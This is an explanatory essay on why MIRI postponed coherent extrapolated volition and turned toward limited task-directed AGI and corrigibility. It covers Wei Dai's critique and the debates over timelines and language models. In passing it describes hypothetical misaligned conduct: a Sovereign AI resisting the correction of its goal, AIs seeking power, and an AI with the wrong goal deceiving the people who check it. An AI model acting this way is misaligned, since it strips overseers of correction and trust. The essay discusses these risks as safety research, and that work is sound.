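# Why MIRI postponed extrapolated volition rather than abandoning it

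## The original plan: one superintelligence acting on extrapolated volition (2004–2013)

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, to the extent that those wishes agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it in 2004. At first he expected the institute to build such an AI itself. By about 2016, he and colleagues there had come to think CEV was too hard for a first attempt. They instead wanted the first advanced AI to carry out one limited task that would gain time.

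MIRI is a nonprofit that Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It took its present name in 2013. It studies artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking that people can do, and above all what might come after it. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the institute's subject as AI that at least equals people across many fields and can improve itself. An AI that improves its own design might go well past the human level, a process that the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". The result would be a superintelligence, far better than any person at nearly every kind of thinking. MIRI staff still expect something like this, and their recent essay *The Problem* says AI is unlikely to stay for long at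 the level of the best human scientists.

A system that powerful would pursue whatever goal its makers had built into it, even if they had intended a different one. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly" for an AI whose actions are benevolent. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) described how programmers might build in the wrong goal. In its example, they train an AI to make people smile, and it covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

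In the same paper he split the making of a Friendly AI into three problems. The programmers must keep a goal stable while the system rewrites its own code, which he thought fairly straightforward in theory. They must find a framework for goals that does not automatically wipe out the human species, which he called "the hard part". And they must choose something good for the AI to do. CEV was his answer to the third problem, which he considered harder than the first but easier than the second. He suspected that people argued about goals because goals were easy to argue about. Anyone who wanted to speculate on the SL4 mailing list about what CEV would decide had to donate to the institute first, at a rate of $10 for 48 hours of discussion.

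### From one person's wish to everyone's

Yudkowsky later illustrated extrapolated volition with an example in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, written for the explanatory website Arbital. A friend asks you to bring orange juice from the refrigerator. You find none, but there is lemonade, and you bring that because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what was there. In his terms, you have extrapolated your friend's volition. You added better information to your model of how your friend decides and used it to predict what they would choose.

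Yudkowsky extrapolates a person in three directions, which are more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after hearing more arguments, in a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization. Self-knowledge can also change a person's mind. A man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it out of the goodness of his heart. When he sees a printout of his own emotions, he finds a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes and changes his mind. Yudkowsky conceded that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control the others.

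The 2004 wording was looser. Yudkowsky described CEV as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. He also roughly measured how far an extrapolated wish was from the person's present self. You would accept a short-distance wish as soon as someone explained it, and a medium-distance wish only after long education and argument. A long-distance wish would be incomprehensible to your present self. He thought people could defensibly extrapolate each other only over short distances, because they are bad at it and too fond of interfering. If a friend had heard the argument and still disagreed, he thought you should accept their answer. He wanted an AI to extrapolate further than this.

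Because billions of people will disagree, CEV acts only where their extrapolated wishes agree. In Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, nearly everyone, however well informed, would presumably object to an AI that turned them into paperclips, so the superintelligence prevents that. People would still differ about pizza toppings, so it leaves the toppings to them. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it. In 2004 Yudkowsky let a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity cancel a weak and confused wish of 60%, and he asked for less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

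Yudkowsky imagined that the AI would model each individual mind in as much detail as the question required, then use the models to predict a range of outcomes and how widely they varied. If they varied too much, the AI was to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. He described CEV as an "initial dynamic", the process that would run first. Its first task was to work out what process people would want in its place, which might not extrapolate anyone's volition.

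### What Yudkowsky wanted from it

One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid fixing present-day morals forever. On Arbital he asked what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had invented superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have been bound by that choice. The 2004 paper makes the same point with the example of American abolitionists, most of whom in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Letting the AI's values drift does not solve the problem, because values can also change for the worse. Yudkowsky therefore needed a test of improvement that did not presuppose which values were right, and he chose to ask whether people would make the change if they learned new facts, heard more arguments or understood themselves better.

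Yudkowsky also wanted to limit moral hazard, the temptation for those who control an AI to use it for their own ends. He wrote that the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. This goal conflicts with safety. If the programmers inspect CEV's output before letting the AI act on it, they may dislike what they find and override it, as the ancient Greeks would if they discovered a future without glorious deaths, but if they refuse on principle to look, they may miss an error that kills everyone.

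In 2004, Yudkowsky suggested a compromise called a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and returns a single yes or no. The programmers could stop the system but not adjust it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He would allow them perhaps three attempts at a starting definition, because he thought anyone who keeps trying until the result pleases them has in effect picked the result. He knew this was only a partial remedy, since whoever writes the first definition of "volition" influences everything after, and he granted that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

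Yudkowsky also hoped that people who disagree about morality could agree on CEV. On Arbital, he compared them to two physicists who dispute the mass of the electron but accept the experimental method as the way to settle it. People with opposed moralities might likewise accept CEV as a procedure, at least while nobody knows what result it will produce. In 2004, he made the argument by asking what advice al-Qaeda programmers would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Since they could not expect him to obey the Qur'an, they could advise him to distrust his present self, extrapolate, and include the whole world. Yudkowsky proposed to follow that advice.

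A commenter on the Arbital page objected that equal weight for every living person is only one of many possible rules. A rich person might prefer weights that follow present influence, and someone else might want the dead included. Equal weights would also reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation the scheme needs. Yudkowsky responded by adding to the page. He defended "the people who are still alive" as the simplest group to include, and described a version in which the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors get an up-or-down vote on the result for everyone. This vote serves the same purpose as the off switch in the 2004 plan, but puts the contributors in control of it. It gives them a reason to cooperate, but offers little to a regulator or a rival researcher outside the project.

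The proposal is based on a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral words refer to. Yudkowsky holds that a person who asks "What is right?" is in effect asking what an idealized version of themselves would want, with all the facts, all the arguments, and full self-knowledge and self-control. On Arbital he argues that this doesn't make morality depend on whatever happens to be in people's heads, because the word "right", as a particular speaker uses it at a particular moment, refers to a fixed standard. If people came to want murder, their words would refer to a different standard, but murder would still be wrong by the one we refer to now. He does not give the collective result, a CEV, the same standing. In 2004 he denied that it has any moral authority and said he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

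### How ready it was

Yudkowsky was open about how unsettled the idea was. Two days after drafting the essay, he decided that he had confused CEV as a first step with CEV as an arrangement to live under. He demoted several of his rules about agreement, left the correction in the text, and remarked that he might "scrap coherent extrapolated volition entirely in 2005". He thought it hopeless to write CEV as an ordinary program, so the builders would need a generally intelligent AI that they could teach to extrapolate. He also wrote that the problems he was still working on might prove "impossible or ill-defined". For instance, he did not know whether an AI could predict people closely enough without its simulations becoming people.

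Yudkowsky called it a real possibility that a selfish majority would prevail in CEV. Perhaps only a fifth of humanity is fundamentally kind, and the other four-fifths, once extrapolated, would vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. The Last Judge could still refuse such an outcome, but Yudkowsky declined to design CEV to rule it out, because programmers who adjust CEV until it gives the result they think is right are no longer asking humanity what it wants.

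But Yudkowsky thought the first version only had to be good enough to answer the question of what should replace it, and programmers could tinker with it for years beforehand. He guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" from a CEV and would prefer to do the rest themselves, and the best use he could imagine for it was to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". The idea of a pause in which people settle their own future was therefore already present in 2004, but the order later changed. In 2004, the superintelligence running CEV was to provide the pause, so a very hard piece of engineering had to work before the pause could begin.

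### Oracles, genies and Sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the kind of machine this required a Sovereign. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AIs into types, which *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading-group guide to the book, summarizes. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A Sovereign acts in the world on its own judgment, pursuing goals that may reach far into the future.

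CEV is a goal for a Sovereign. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes it as an autonomous and open-ended mission, and in 2004 he had already written that the programmers must eventually make their last decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion. A genie's owners keep giving it orders, so the temptation to misuse it lasts as long as they own it. Bostrom thought the difference between genies and Sovereigns was small. Each type could more or less imitate the others, and the safest type is less obvious than it looks. The types differ mainly in how much say people keep while the machine runs, and a Sovereign acting on CEV leaves them very little beyond the influence of their extrapolated wishes.

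### Who was to build it

According to Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute was founded to speed up the development of AI and began to concentrate on risk in 2005, though Yudkowsky's papers from 2001 and 2004 show that he was already working on the dangers. The institute meant to build AI in both periods. *The Singularity Institute* (April 2004), a blog post, quotes the institute describing itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", by which it meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence.

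The CEV paper, a month later, takes the same role for granted. Yudkowsky pictured his side raising the money, finding the people, solving the technical problems and starting a superintelligence before anyone else built a careless one. When a questioner objected that a machine would be solving humanity's problems from outside, he replied that the moral responsibility could go "to the Singularity Institute and its donors". He was blunter in a video that went online in 2011, parts of which a commenter on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) transcribed. He gave the institute's core reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us", and said his job as a research fellow was to figure out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one.

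These are Yudkowsky's words, and the official documents were drier. In its 2011 strategic plan, the Singularity Institute proposed work that would have been useful no matter who built the AI: recruiting researchers for open problems in Friendly AI theory, continuing to run its Singularity Summit conference, and cultivating the community around LessWrong, a discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays.

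By 2013 MIRI's two leading figures disagreed about whether it should try to build Friendly AI itself. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, described the disagreement in *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser was less confident that MIRI should try. Early that year they agreed on a compromise mission statement for the bylaws, which made building the AI a last resort. MIRI would do research, raise awareness, advise researchers and leaders, and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser hoped this last step would never be necessary, and noted that few people thought a nonprofit had much chance of being first.

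Yudkowsky explained his own position in an October 2013 conversation with Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and now the head of the AI company Anthropic (MIRI 2014). MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, so the quotations may not be his exact words. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky says that civilization is not dealing with the problem of making AI friendly and concludes, "so our mission: just go do it." He later says that the work need not happen "in MIRI's basement", but that it has to be done by a project that cares about safety from the ground up, far more than any existing one did. He had little hope of handing results to an unrelated team on the verge of success. This is a softer claim than the one in the video, but it still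 calls for an unusually careful group to build the AI that decides the future.

### Wei Dai's case against the plan

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, had been objecting to this since 2004, when he urged the institute to publicize the dangers of unsafe AI and to look into raising human intelligence instead. In 2013, in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, he asked how a team could ever believe it had correctly solved a whole range of philosophical problems, given how past attempts had gone. When he returned to the argument in 2025, he expected defenders of the old plan to say that it was worth a try because nobody in 2013 could have known how hard alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) would be. He thought the plan would have been bad even if alignment had been easy, and gave five reasons.

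MIRI was relying on its own new and disputed metaethics. A small team could not expect to find every hidden safety problem, so it would never have good grounds to launch the superintelligence. Only a reckless team would launch it anyway, and the plan was pointless if a careful team never would. Success would at some point have given a few people world-altering power, and most of the world, had it known, would not have trusted them with it. The plan also drew others into the race, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to be heard.

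The point about metaethics is a particular problem for CEV, which Yudkowsky designed so that the programmers' moral opinions would not matter. This partly works, because if a moral argument would convince anyone who heard it with an open mind, extrapolated people would accept it too, and the system would follow. But before running the machine, the programmers would have to settle the philosophical question of whether what people would want under better conditions is the right thing to ask about. CEV can correct a mistake about, say, the treatment of animals, but it is much less clear that it can correct a mistake about this question, because the programmers' answer determines what the system treats as a correction.

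The most developed reply came from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who described it as three parts honest opinion and one part devil's advocacy. He thought Wei Dai had conflated Yudkowsky's attempt to build a Friendly AI with his telling the world that superintelligence was possible and dangerous. Wei Dai's evidence on the race was that Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, first heard of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later made an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel. Both facts concern Yudkowsky's talks and introductions rather than his attempt to build a Friendly AI. Byrnes doubted that anyone founded DeepMind to beat MIRI to the goal, and guessed that its founders expected MIRI to fail. Another commenter asked for examples of the plan itself causing others to join the race. On Wei Dai's evidence, the charge of starting a race is the weakest of the five.

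Byrnes accepted that the rest described real evils but thought them unavoidable, because somebody would build superintelligence, and whoever did would also improvise their philosophy, overlook hidden problems, gather dangerous power and act without the world's consent. The case for the plan had always been that every alternative was worse, so a critic had to compare it with one. Wei Dai's alternative was to produce many more extremely intelligent people, by cloning or embryo selection, and to try to hold back AI until they grew up. Byrnes answered that living geniuses had so far done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and that having more geniuses would probably speed up both.

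Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also disputed the post's history. He had spent hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade and did not recognize the plan to "take over the world" that the post originally described. He remembered technical research, building up a field, and trying to improve the judgment of key decision-makers. Wei Dai changed the phrase to building "a world-altering Friendly AI" but kept the substance, saying that he meant the period more than twelve years earlier, before Habryka's time around MIRI. After rereading the old debates, Habryka granted that people had seriously argued for simply building the AI, but he also found more hedging than Wei Dai's account suggests. Yudkowsky had written that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing human beings, and that he "may switch jobs" if a better technique existed. Carl Shulman,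 a researcher close to the institute, had expected a good team to be able to abandon a design it could not show to be safe, and Habryka thought MIRI later did roughly that.

A willingness to stop answers the charge of recklessness, but it does not help a team that wrongly believes it has succeeded. Wei Dai's argument was stronger on this point. One commenter held that a team should go ahead if it had a real solution, had checked it many times and had worked out a decent way to govern its use. Wei Dai replied that in cryptography, his own field, researchers have published proofs that a system is secure, the whole research community has had every reason to look for flaws, and years later someone has found that the proof rested on a false assumption. A small group working fast and in secret would get far less scrutiny on a far harder problem. Yudkowsky's rule in 2004 was to start nothing irrevocable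 until the AI had proved better than its programmers at checking such designs, but somebody still has to judge whether it has. By Wei Dai's own account, these arguments did not move MIRI, which gave up the plan mainly because of new evidence about how hard the technical problem was.

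## Why extrapolated volition looked too hard for a first attempt

Yudkowsky explained the technical difficulty on an Arbital page from the mid-2010s that he was still editing in August 2023. He continued to see CEV as the ideal thing to do with an autonomous superintelligence, but only for builders who were extremely confident that they could align it on a very complicated target. He thought it unlikely that anyone would manage this with their first smarter-than-human machine, and gave three reasons under the heading "Scary design challenges".

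### The design challenges

One reason is that a CEV system would have an autonomous and open-ended mission. An AI told to cure one patient's cancer would be finished once the patient was well, but a system carrying out humanity's extrapolated wishes could nearly always do a little better with more resources, more computing power or a closer study of human minds. It would therefore have a reason to pursue all of these and to improve itself as far as it could. It would also decide for itself what is good in the long run, without anyone checking each of its plans.

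Yudkowsky gave a rough estimate of the extra difficulty while arguing with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, in the comments under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. He compared a machine that carries out short-term requests from people with one that runs something like CEV and does whatever it judges to be a good idea. The first machine describes its plans and their likely consequences, lets people check them, and carries them out with as few side effects as it can. He thought it more than 50% likely that the CEV machine is "a LOT harder to build (and know that you've built)". But he saw some chance that almost all the difficulty lies in keeping an AI's goals stable and getting it to do anything its makers specify at all. In that case CEV would be perhaps 1% harder than a limited task, and there would be much less reason to postpone it.

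The next problem, in Yudkowsky's words, is that "CEV is a weird goal. It involves recursion." His 2004 definition asks for wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted", so the AI must extrapolate people's wishes to learn how they would want them extrapolated. Programmers can break the circle by supplying a starting definition and letting the system improve on it, but then each version chooses its successor by its own standards. If the starting definition slightly favors people who argue fluently, the extrapolated humanity that the system consults will lean the same way and may well approve a successor with the same bias. The predictions are circular too. Yudkowsky notes on Arbital that nobody can simply ask an AI what civilization will think in a thousand years, because what the AI does in the meantime affects the answer.

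The last of the three problems is that terms such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" are themselves complicated and value-laden. A person can learn the same facts in different orders, from a patient teacher or a skilled propagandist, and may end up with different opinions. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A sufficiently intelligent helper could work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. Yudkowsky concedes that the answer might vary wildly with how the helper explained this, and then falls back on something simpler, such as letting the person choose their own toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. If people's considered views about the future of humanity also depend on how somebody explains things to them, then whoever defines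 "know more" has a good deal of influence over the result.

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* describes an AI that tells its user that a sufficiently superhuman version of them would want them to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, because it might change their mind about some things. The spiral may well change their mind, but it could do so the way hypnosis does rather than the way a good argument does. Telling these apart requires deciding which influences on a mind are legitimate, and a programmer can't settle that by adding more facts.

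### Three layers

The same page ranks AI systems by how well they understand their users' intentions. Most of its examples involve an order to cure a patient's cancer.

1. The AI understands nothing about what people intend. It may propose to remove the cancer in a way that kills the patient, and people have to veto every such plan.
2. It knows roughly what people care about, such as health, so it plans to seal the blood vessels it cuts and needs fewer rounds of questions.
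3. It has a model of what its users believe, and reports where it expects a different result from the one they expect.
4. It has a predictive model of its users' psychology. It could read a large collection of online writing and infer that someone who asks for a cure wants the patient to be healthier. Yudkowsky calls this "Do What I Know I Mean".
5. It notices when some further piece of knowledge might change the user's mind. Unless people trust its model a great deal, it should then warn the user and leave the decision to them.
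6. It acts on extrapolated volition.

Since nobody could program CEV directly, Yudkowsky thought the builders might first need an agent that does what it knows its users mean, and would then tell that agent to carry out CEV. But this kind of understanding is also too complicated to specify formally, so they would need a more basic system that can learn goals from teaching. CEV would be the top of three layers, with the goal-learning system at the bottom. On Arbital, Yudkowsky says this arrangement would hold at least until the CEV system first changes its own code. After that, the structure that people built and tested may no longer exist.

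Suppose, to use an invented number, that each layer has an 80% chance of working if the layer beneath it works. The chance that all three work is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. To reach 90% overall, the builders would need about 96.5% for each layer. Their odds may be better than these figures suggest if whatever makes one layer work also helps the next. They may also be worse, because a subtle misunderstanding in the goal-learning system could pass every test until CEV relies on it.

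A limited task has the same problem, because it also needs a system that learns goals and some understanding of what its users mean. If each of these two layers has an 80% chance of working, the chance that both work is 64%. That is better than the 51% for CEV but still terrible for a machine that might kill everyone. Having fewer layers is therefore a fairly weak argument for starting with a limited task. What people can do after a failure matters much more. If the builders of the two-layer machine catch half of its failures in time and repair them, their chance of success rises from 64% to 82%, while the chance for a CEV system that nobody can repair stays at 51%.

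Users are also tempted to stop reviewing an AI's plans as it gets better at guessing what they want. Arbital describes a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency" in which the AI is almost always right and occasionally very wrong. The page contrasts 99% accuracy, which means ten mistakes in a thousand decisions, with 99.999999%, which means one in a hundred million. An AI that makes its own decisions over a very long future needs accuracy closer to the second figure, because nobody is there to catch its mistakes.

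### Errors that nobody can take back

A mistake in a Sovereign's final goal is unusually hard to fix because the system evaluates every proposed change by the goal it already has. Suppose the builders define "know more" badly, so their CEV system gives weight to wishes people would have only after something like the glowing spiral. When the builders try to correct the definition, the system predicts that the corrected version would do less to achieve its current goal, which gives it a reason to stop them. By then it is also far more capable than they are. It would treat their protests as weak evidence of a mistake, since even a correct CEV system is supposed to overrule people's present opinions when it predicts they would change their minds.

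Careful testing beforehand helps less than one might hope. Yudkowsky warns on Arbital that a project should not take a dozen tries at defining CEV, because whatever definition finally passed would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden". In 2004 he had already worried about programmers who keep trying until the result pleases them. But even programmers with no preference about the outcome would select for flaws they can't see if they rejected every definition with a visible flaw. The Arbital page is itself an example, since Yudkowsky cited a bargaining rule there and didn't add a warning about it until 2023, in response to a reader's objection.

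People may survive an error in a limited task because the AI needs less power to perform it. In *Limited AGI* (last updated in 2017), Yudkowsky argues that an AI with a task of limited scope may need only limited material and mental abilities. Its builders can then follow the rule "don't run the search", meaning that the AI never looks for dangerous plans. A Sovereign has to search very widely, and its builders must make sure that the search returns the right answer. If a limited AI misunderstands its order, people may still be able to notice and stop it before it starts another task.

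Yudkowsky hedges this comparison with "may", and it favors the limited AI only if the AI's limits hold. More power is useful for almost any purpose, so even an AI with a modest task has a reason to seek it, and its builders would have to remove that reason throughout the system. They would also find it hard to withhold one specific ability, because an AI can often derive it from more general ones. And any task large enough to change the world's situation requires a good deal of ability.

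Christiano thought that Yudkowsky exaggerated the danger of misjudging what people want. He was more worried about a machine that intelligently pursues alien goals. A machine that mispredicts people's wishes will do things they don't quite want for a while, which he considered regrettable but no worse than other errors. He imagined a limited AI that rarely consults its user and mostly acts on its prediction of what the user would say. He argued that such a system would be unlikely to predict an instruction that obviously leads to the user's death, and that it doesn't need a complete account of human values to avoid that mistake. In a comment of December 31, Yudkowsky (2015) granted that this design would be about as safe as the AI it copies "so long as nothing goes wrong". But he feared that a powerful search for approved plans would find a deadly one that the user would approve by mistake.

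Neither of them could settle this without a design to examine. But Christiano's argument works best where people remain in charge and can tolerate a few bad weeks, and a Sovereign removes those conditions. His optimism about small errors supports building a limited or closely supervised AI first more than it supports starting with CEV.

### Twenty years or less

Yudkowsky thought CEV would be a good first target only if the idea was formally simpler than it seemed and AGI was also unusually far away, giving researchers time to do a great deal of safety work in advance. "If AGI is 20 years out (or less)", he wrote, it seems wiser to think in terms of a Task AGI, which carries out limited orders from people. It would perform a fairly simple pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone from soon destroying the world with AGI. People could agree in advance to pursue CEV as their next project.

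He does not derive the twenty-year figure, and it is best read as a rough estimate of how long the preparatory work would take. The period would end in the mid-2030s if counted from the mid-2010s, or in 2046 if counted from December 2026.

Some current forecasts are well within that limit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its estimates in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent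 evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In the group's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November was less than 4%.

A larger panel expects AGI much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median for superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, is 2047. Both medians fall just after Yudkowsky's twenty years.

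The panel was asked about an AI that is on sale and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. That is a demanding milestone, and an AI could be dangerous well before meeting it. The panel also answered in April and May, months before METR's estimate, and there are signs that it was too cautious. Its median expert expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

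Even by the panel's figures, a project could not count on having twenty years. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Builders who chose CEV because 2050 was the most likely date would accept about a 20% chance of running out of time within thirteen years.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction as the AI Futures Project. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, although there are still many skeptics. Competition shortens the time further. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argued that nobody could teach an AI CEV on a first try, and that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. So a careful team that reached AGI first could not spend a decade perfecting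 its definition of volition.

### What language models changed

Yudkowsky wrote his list before language models could hold a conversation, and they now seem to understand human values well. They learn from enormous amounts of text, and developers then train them on people's ratings of their answers. If a machine can tell its users what is good, specifying human values may no longer be the hard part.

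Matthew Barnett, who has worked on AI forecasting, made the best-known case for this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that an AI might understand human values and still lie about them or keep silent, so it is more useful to have a function that openly reports how good or bad an outcome is when people query it. Barnett said that MIRI's researchers had expected such a function to be hard to specify, and had separately expected it to be hard to make an AI care about its outputs. He thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was well on the way to solving the specification problem about as well as an ordinary person could. He did not claim that alignment was easy, or that MIRI had thought a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

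Barnett had some good evidence about what MIRI used to say. In a 2016 paper, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI after Muehlhauser, wrote that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares told the story of Mickey Mouse enchanting a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room because Mickey's order left out other things he cared about. Soares called the story "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, but current models rarely make that kind of mistake. Barnett also found that in 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". That suggests Yudkowsky expected AI to master language late. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, acknowledged that neither of them had predicted such good language ability so early.

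In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. He said the difficulty was always in getting something into the AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values matters because it increases how much has to be put there. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine but are no reason to think anyone can. Bensinger asked how exactly GPT-4 would help, pointing out that a programmer can also write a short instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks that solves alignment.

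One critic answered that developers can make a system reason in readable text, and that this can compete with less readable methods. Another objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing of the situation, whereas a language model inside an AI could share the AI's whole train of thought. These advantages are real, but they depend on the AI consulting its knowledge of human values when it decides what to do, and on the written reasoning being an honest account of the decision. Both conditions have more to do with motivation than with knowledge.

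A commenter who shared MIRI's view stated the problem more carefully than either side had. He granted that current language models care about people's preferences, but doubted that a powerful AI would care about them robustly, without also caring about something else. He also doubted that its concern would carry over to new situations and survive much stronger optimization. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, added that an AI might be safe as a chatbot and unsafe as a robot, because acting in the physical world gives it many more chances to exploit small differences between its values and ours. Good behavior in conversation is some evidence about an AI's motivation, but conversation is the setting where those differences do the least harm.

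Barnett and Soares also meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the judgments ordinary people make when asked. Soares meant whatever people would find worth pursuing after long and careful thought, which is close to CEV. He wrote that people's answers to ethical dilemmas don't contain this, and that even people can't state it directly in a form suitable for a superintelligence. He agreed that the task becomes much easier if the builders can point the AI at people and tell it to work out the rest, as CEV does. But if they pointed it at a language model's representation of people, he expected small flaws in how that representation captured people's reasoning and reflection to grow into large differences in the outcome. Barnett replied that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people's ability to pick out what is worth pursuing, and that if ordinary people can't do it either, MIRI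 was setting an unreasonable standard.

That complaint is fair for AI in general. Yudkowsky had written that by "alignment" he meant something as modest as an AI that does not take everybody apart, and an average person's judgment is good enough to rule out that outcome. The complaint is weaker for CEV, which by definition goes beyond what people can now judge. Developers can compare a model's answer about a burning building with what people say, but no one can supply the corresponding answers for a humanity that knows everything the AI knows.

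A year after his post, Barnett said that his language had been careless, but he stood by its content. He restated his main point as a claim about behavior, that language models usually do what their users intend and do not follow instructions to a literal extreme. More recent writers have not taken this as settling the question. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) grants that there were reasons to feel good about current language models but argues that many of those reasons now apply less than they did. It also disputes that alignment is quite as intractable as Yudkowsky believes. Lifland and colleagues, writing in November 2026 about systems far more capable than GPT-4, say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Both are expert judgments rather than experiments, but they show that doubts about AI motivation have persisted through several years of improvement in following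 instructions.

Barnett's evidence does the most to weaken the objection about value-laden terms, especially for the middle layer of Yudkowsky's design. That layer is an AI that learns human psychology from a mass of online writing, and developers have since built something fairly close to it. With the invented numbers, raising this layer's chance of working from 80% to 95% would raise the overall chance of success from 51% to about 61%. The extrapolation on top of it and the recursion remain difficult. MIRI's reply is about the goal-learning system at the bottom, and whether training gives an AI the intended goal or only the intended behavior. Neither side's evidence much affects the objection that the mission is open-ended and that nobody could correct a mistake in it. A better model of human psychology could even make this problem worse, because it would help an AI with the wrong goal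 deceive the people checking it.

MIRI's reply also weakens its own case. Soares has long said that most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, and that choosing the goal is the smaller part. If so, the complexity of CEV matters less than Yudkowsky's list implies, and the possibility he raised in 2015, that CEV might be only 1% harder than a limited task, looks more plausible. The case for postponing CEV then depends mainly on the limited AI needing less power and leaving people able to correct it.

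Better understanding of human intentions helps a limited AI at least as much as it helps CEV, since people can judge whether a cure or a rescue is what they meant. Yudkowsky's exception also required both that CEV be simpler to specify than he feared and that builders have enough time for the safety work he asked for. Language models make the first condition somewhat more believable, but most forecasts now leave less time than he wanted.

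## Task-directed AGI as the easier first target (2014–2016)

Between 2014 and 2016, MIRI began to study how to build an AI that needs only limited power and lets people correct it. Nobody at MIRI announced that the target had changed from CEV to a Task AGI. Judging by the dates on their writing, Yudkowsky had changed his mind by the end of 2015, and the institute followed in the spring of 2016.

The earliest sign of the shift toward task-directed AGI is MIRI's October 2014 paper on corrigibility, the property that lets an AI's makers correct it or shut it down even where its goals differ from theirs. In *New paper* (2014), MIRI called corrigibility "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". The corrigibility paper doesn't discuss limited tasks, and the builders of a Sovereign would have wanted corrigibility too. By December 2015, Yudkowsky had written Arbital's page on task-directed AGI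 and was defending it against Christiano in the comments. Early drafts of the page still used Bostrom's word "genie" and listed two arguments against the idea: moral hazard and the worry that a genie might only look easier to build.

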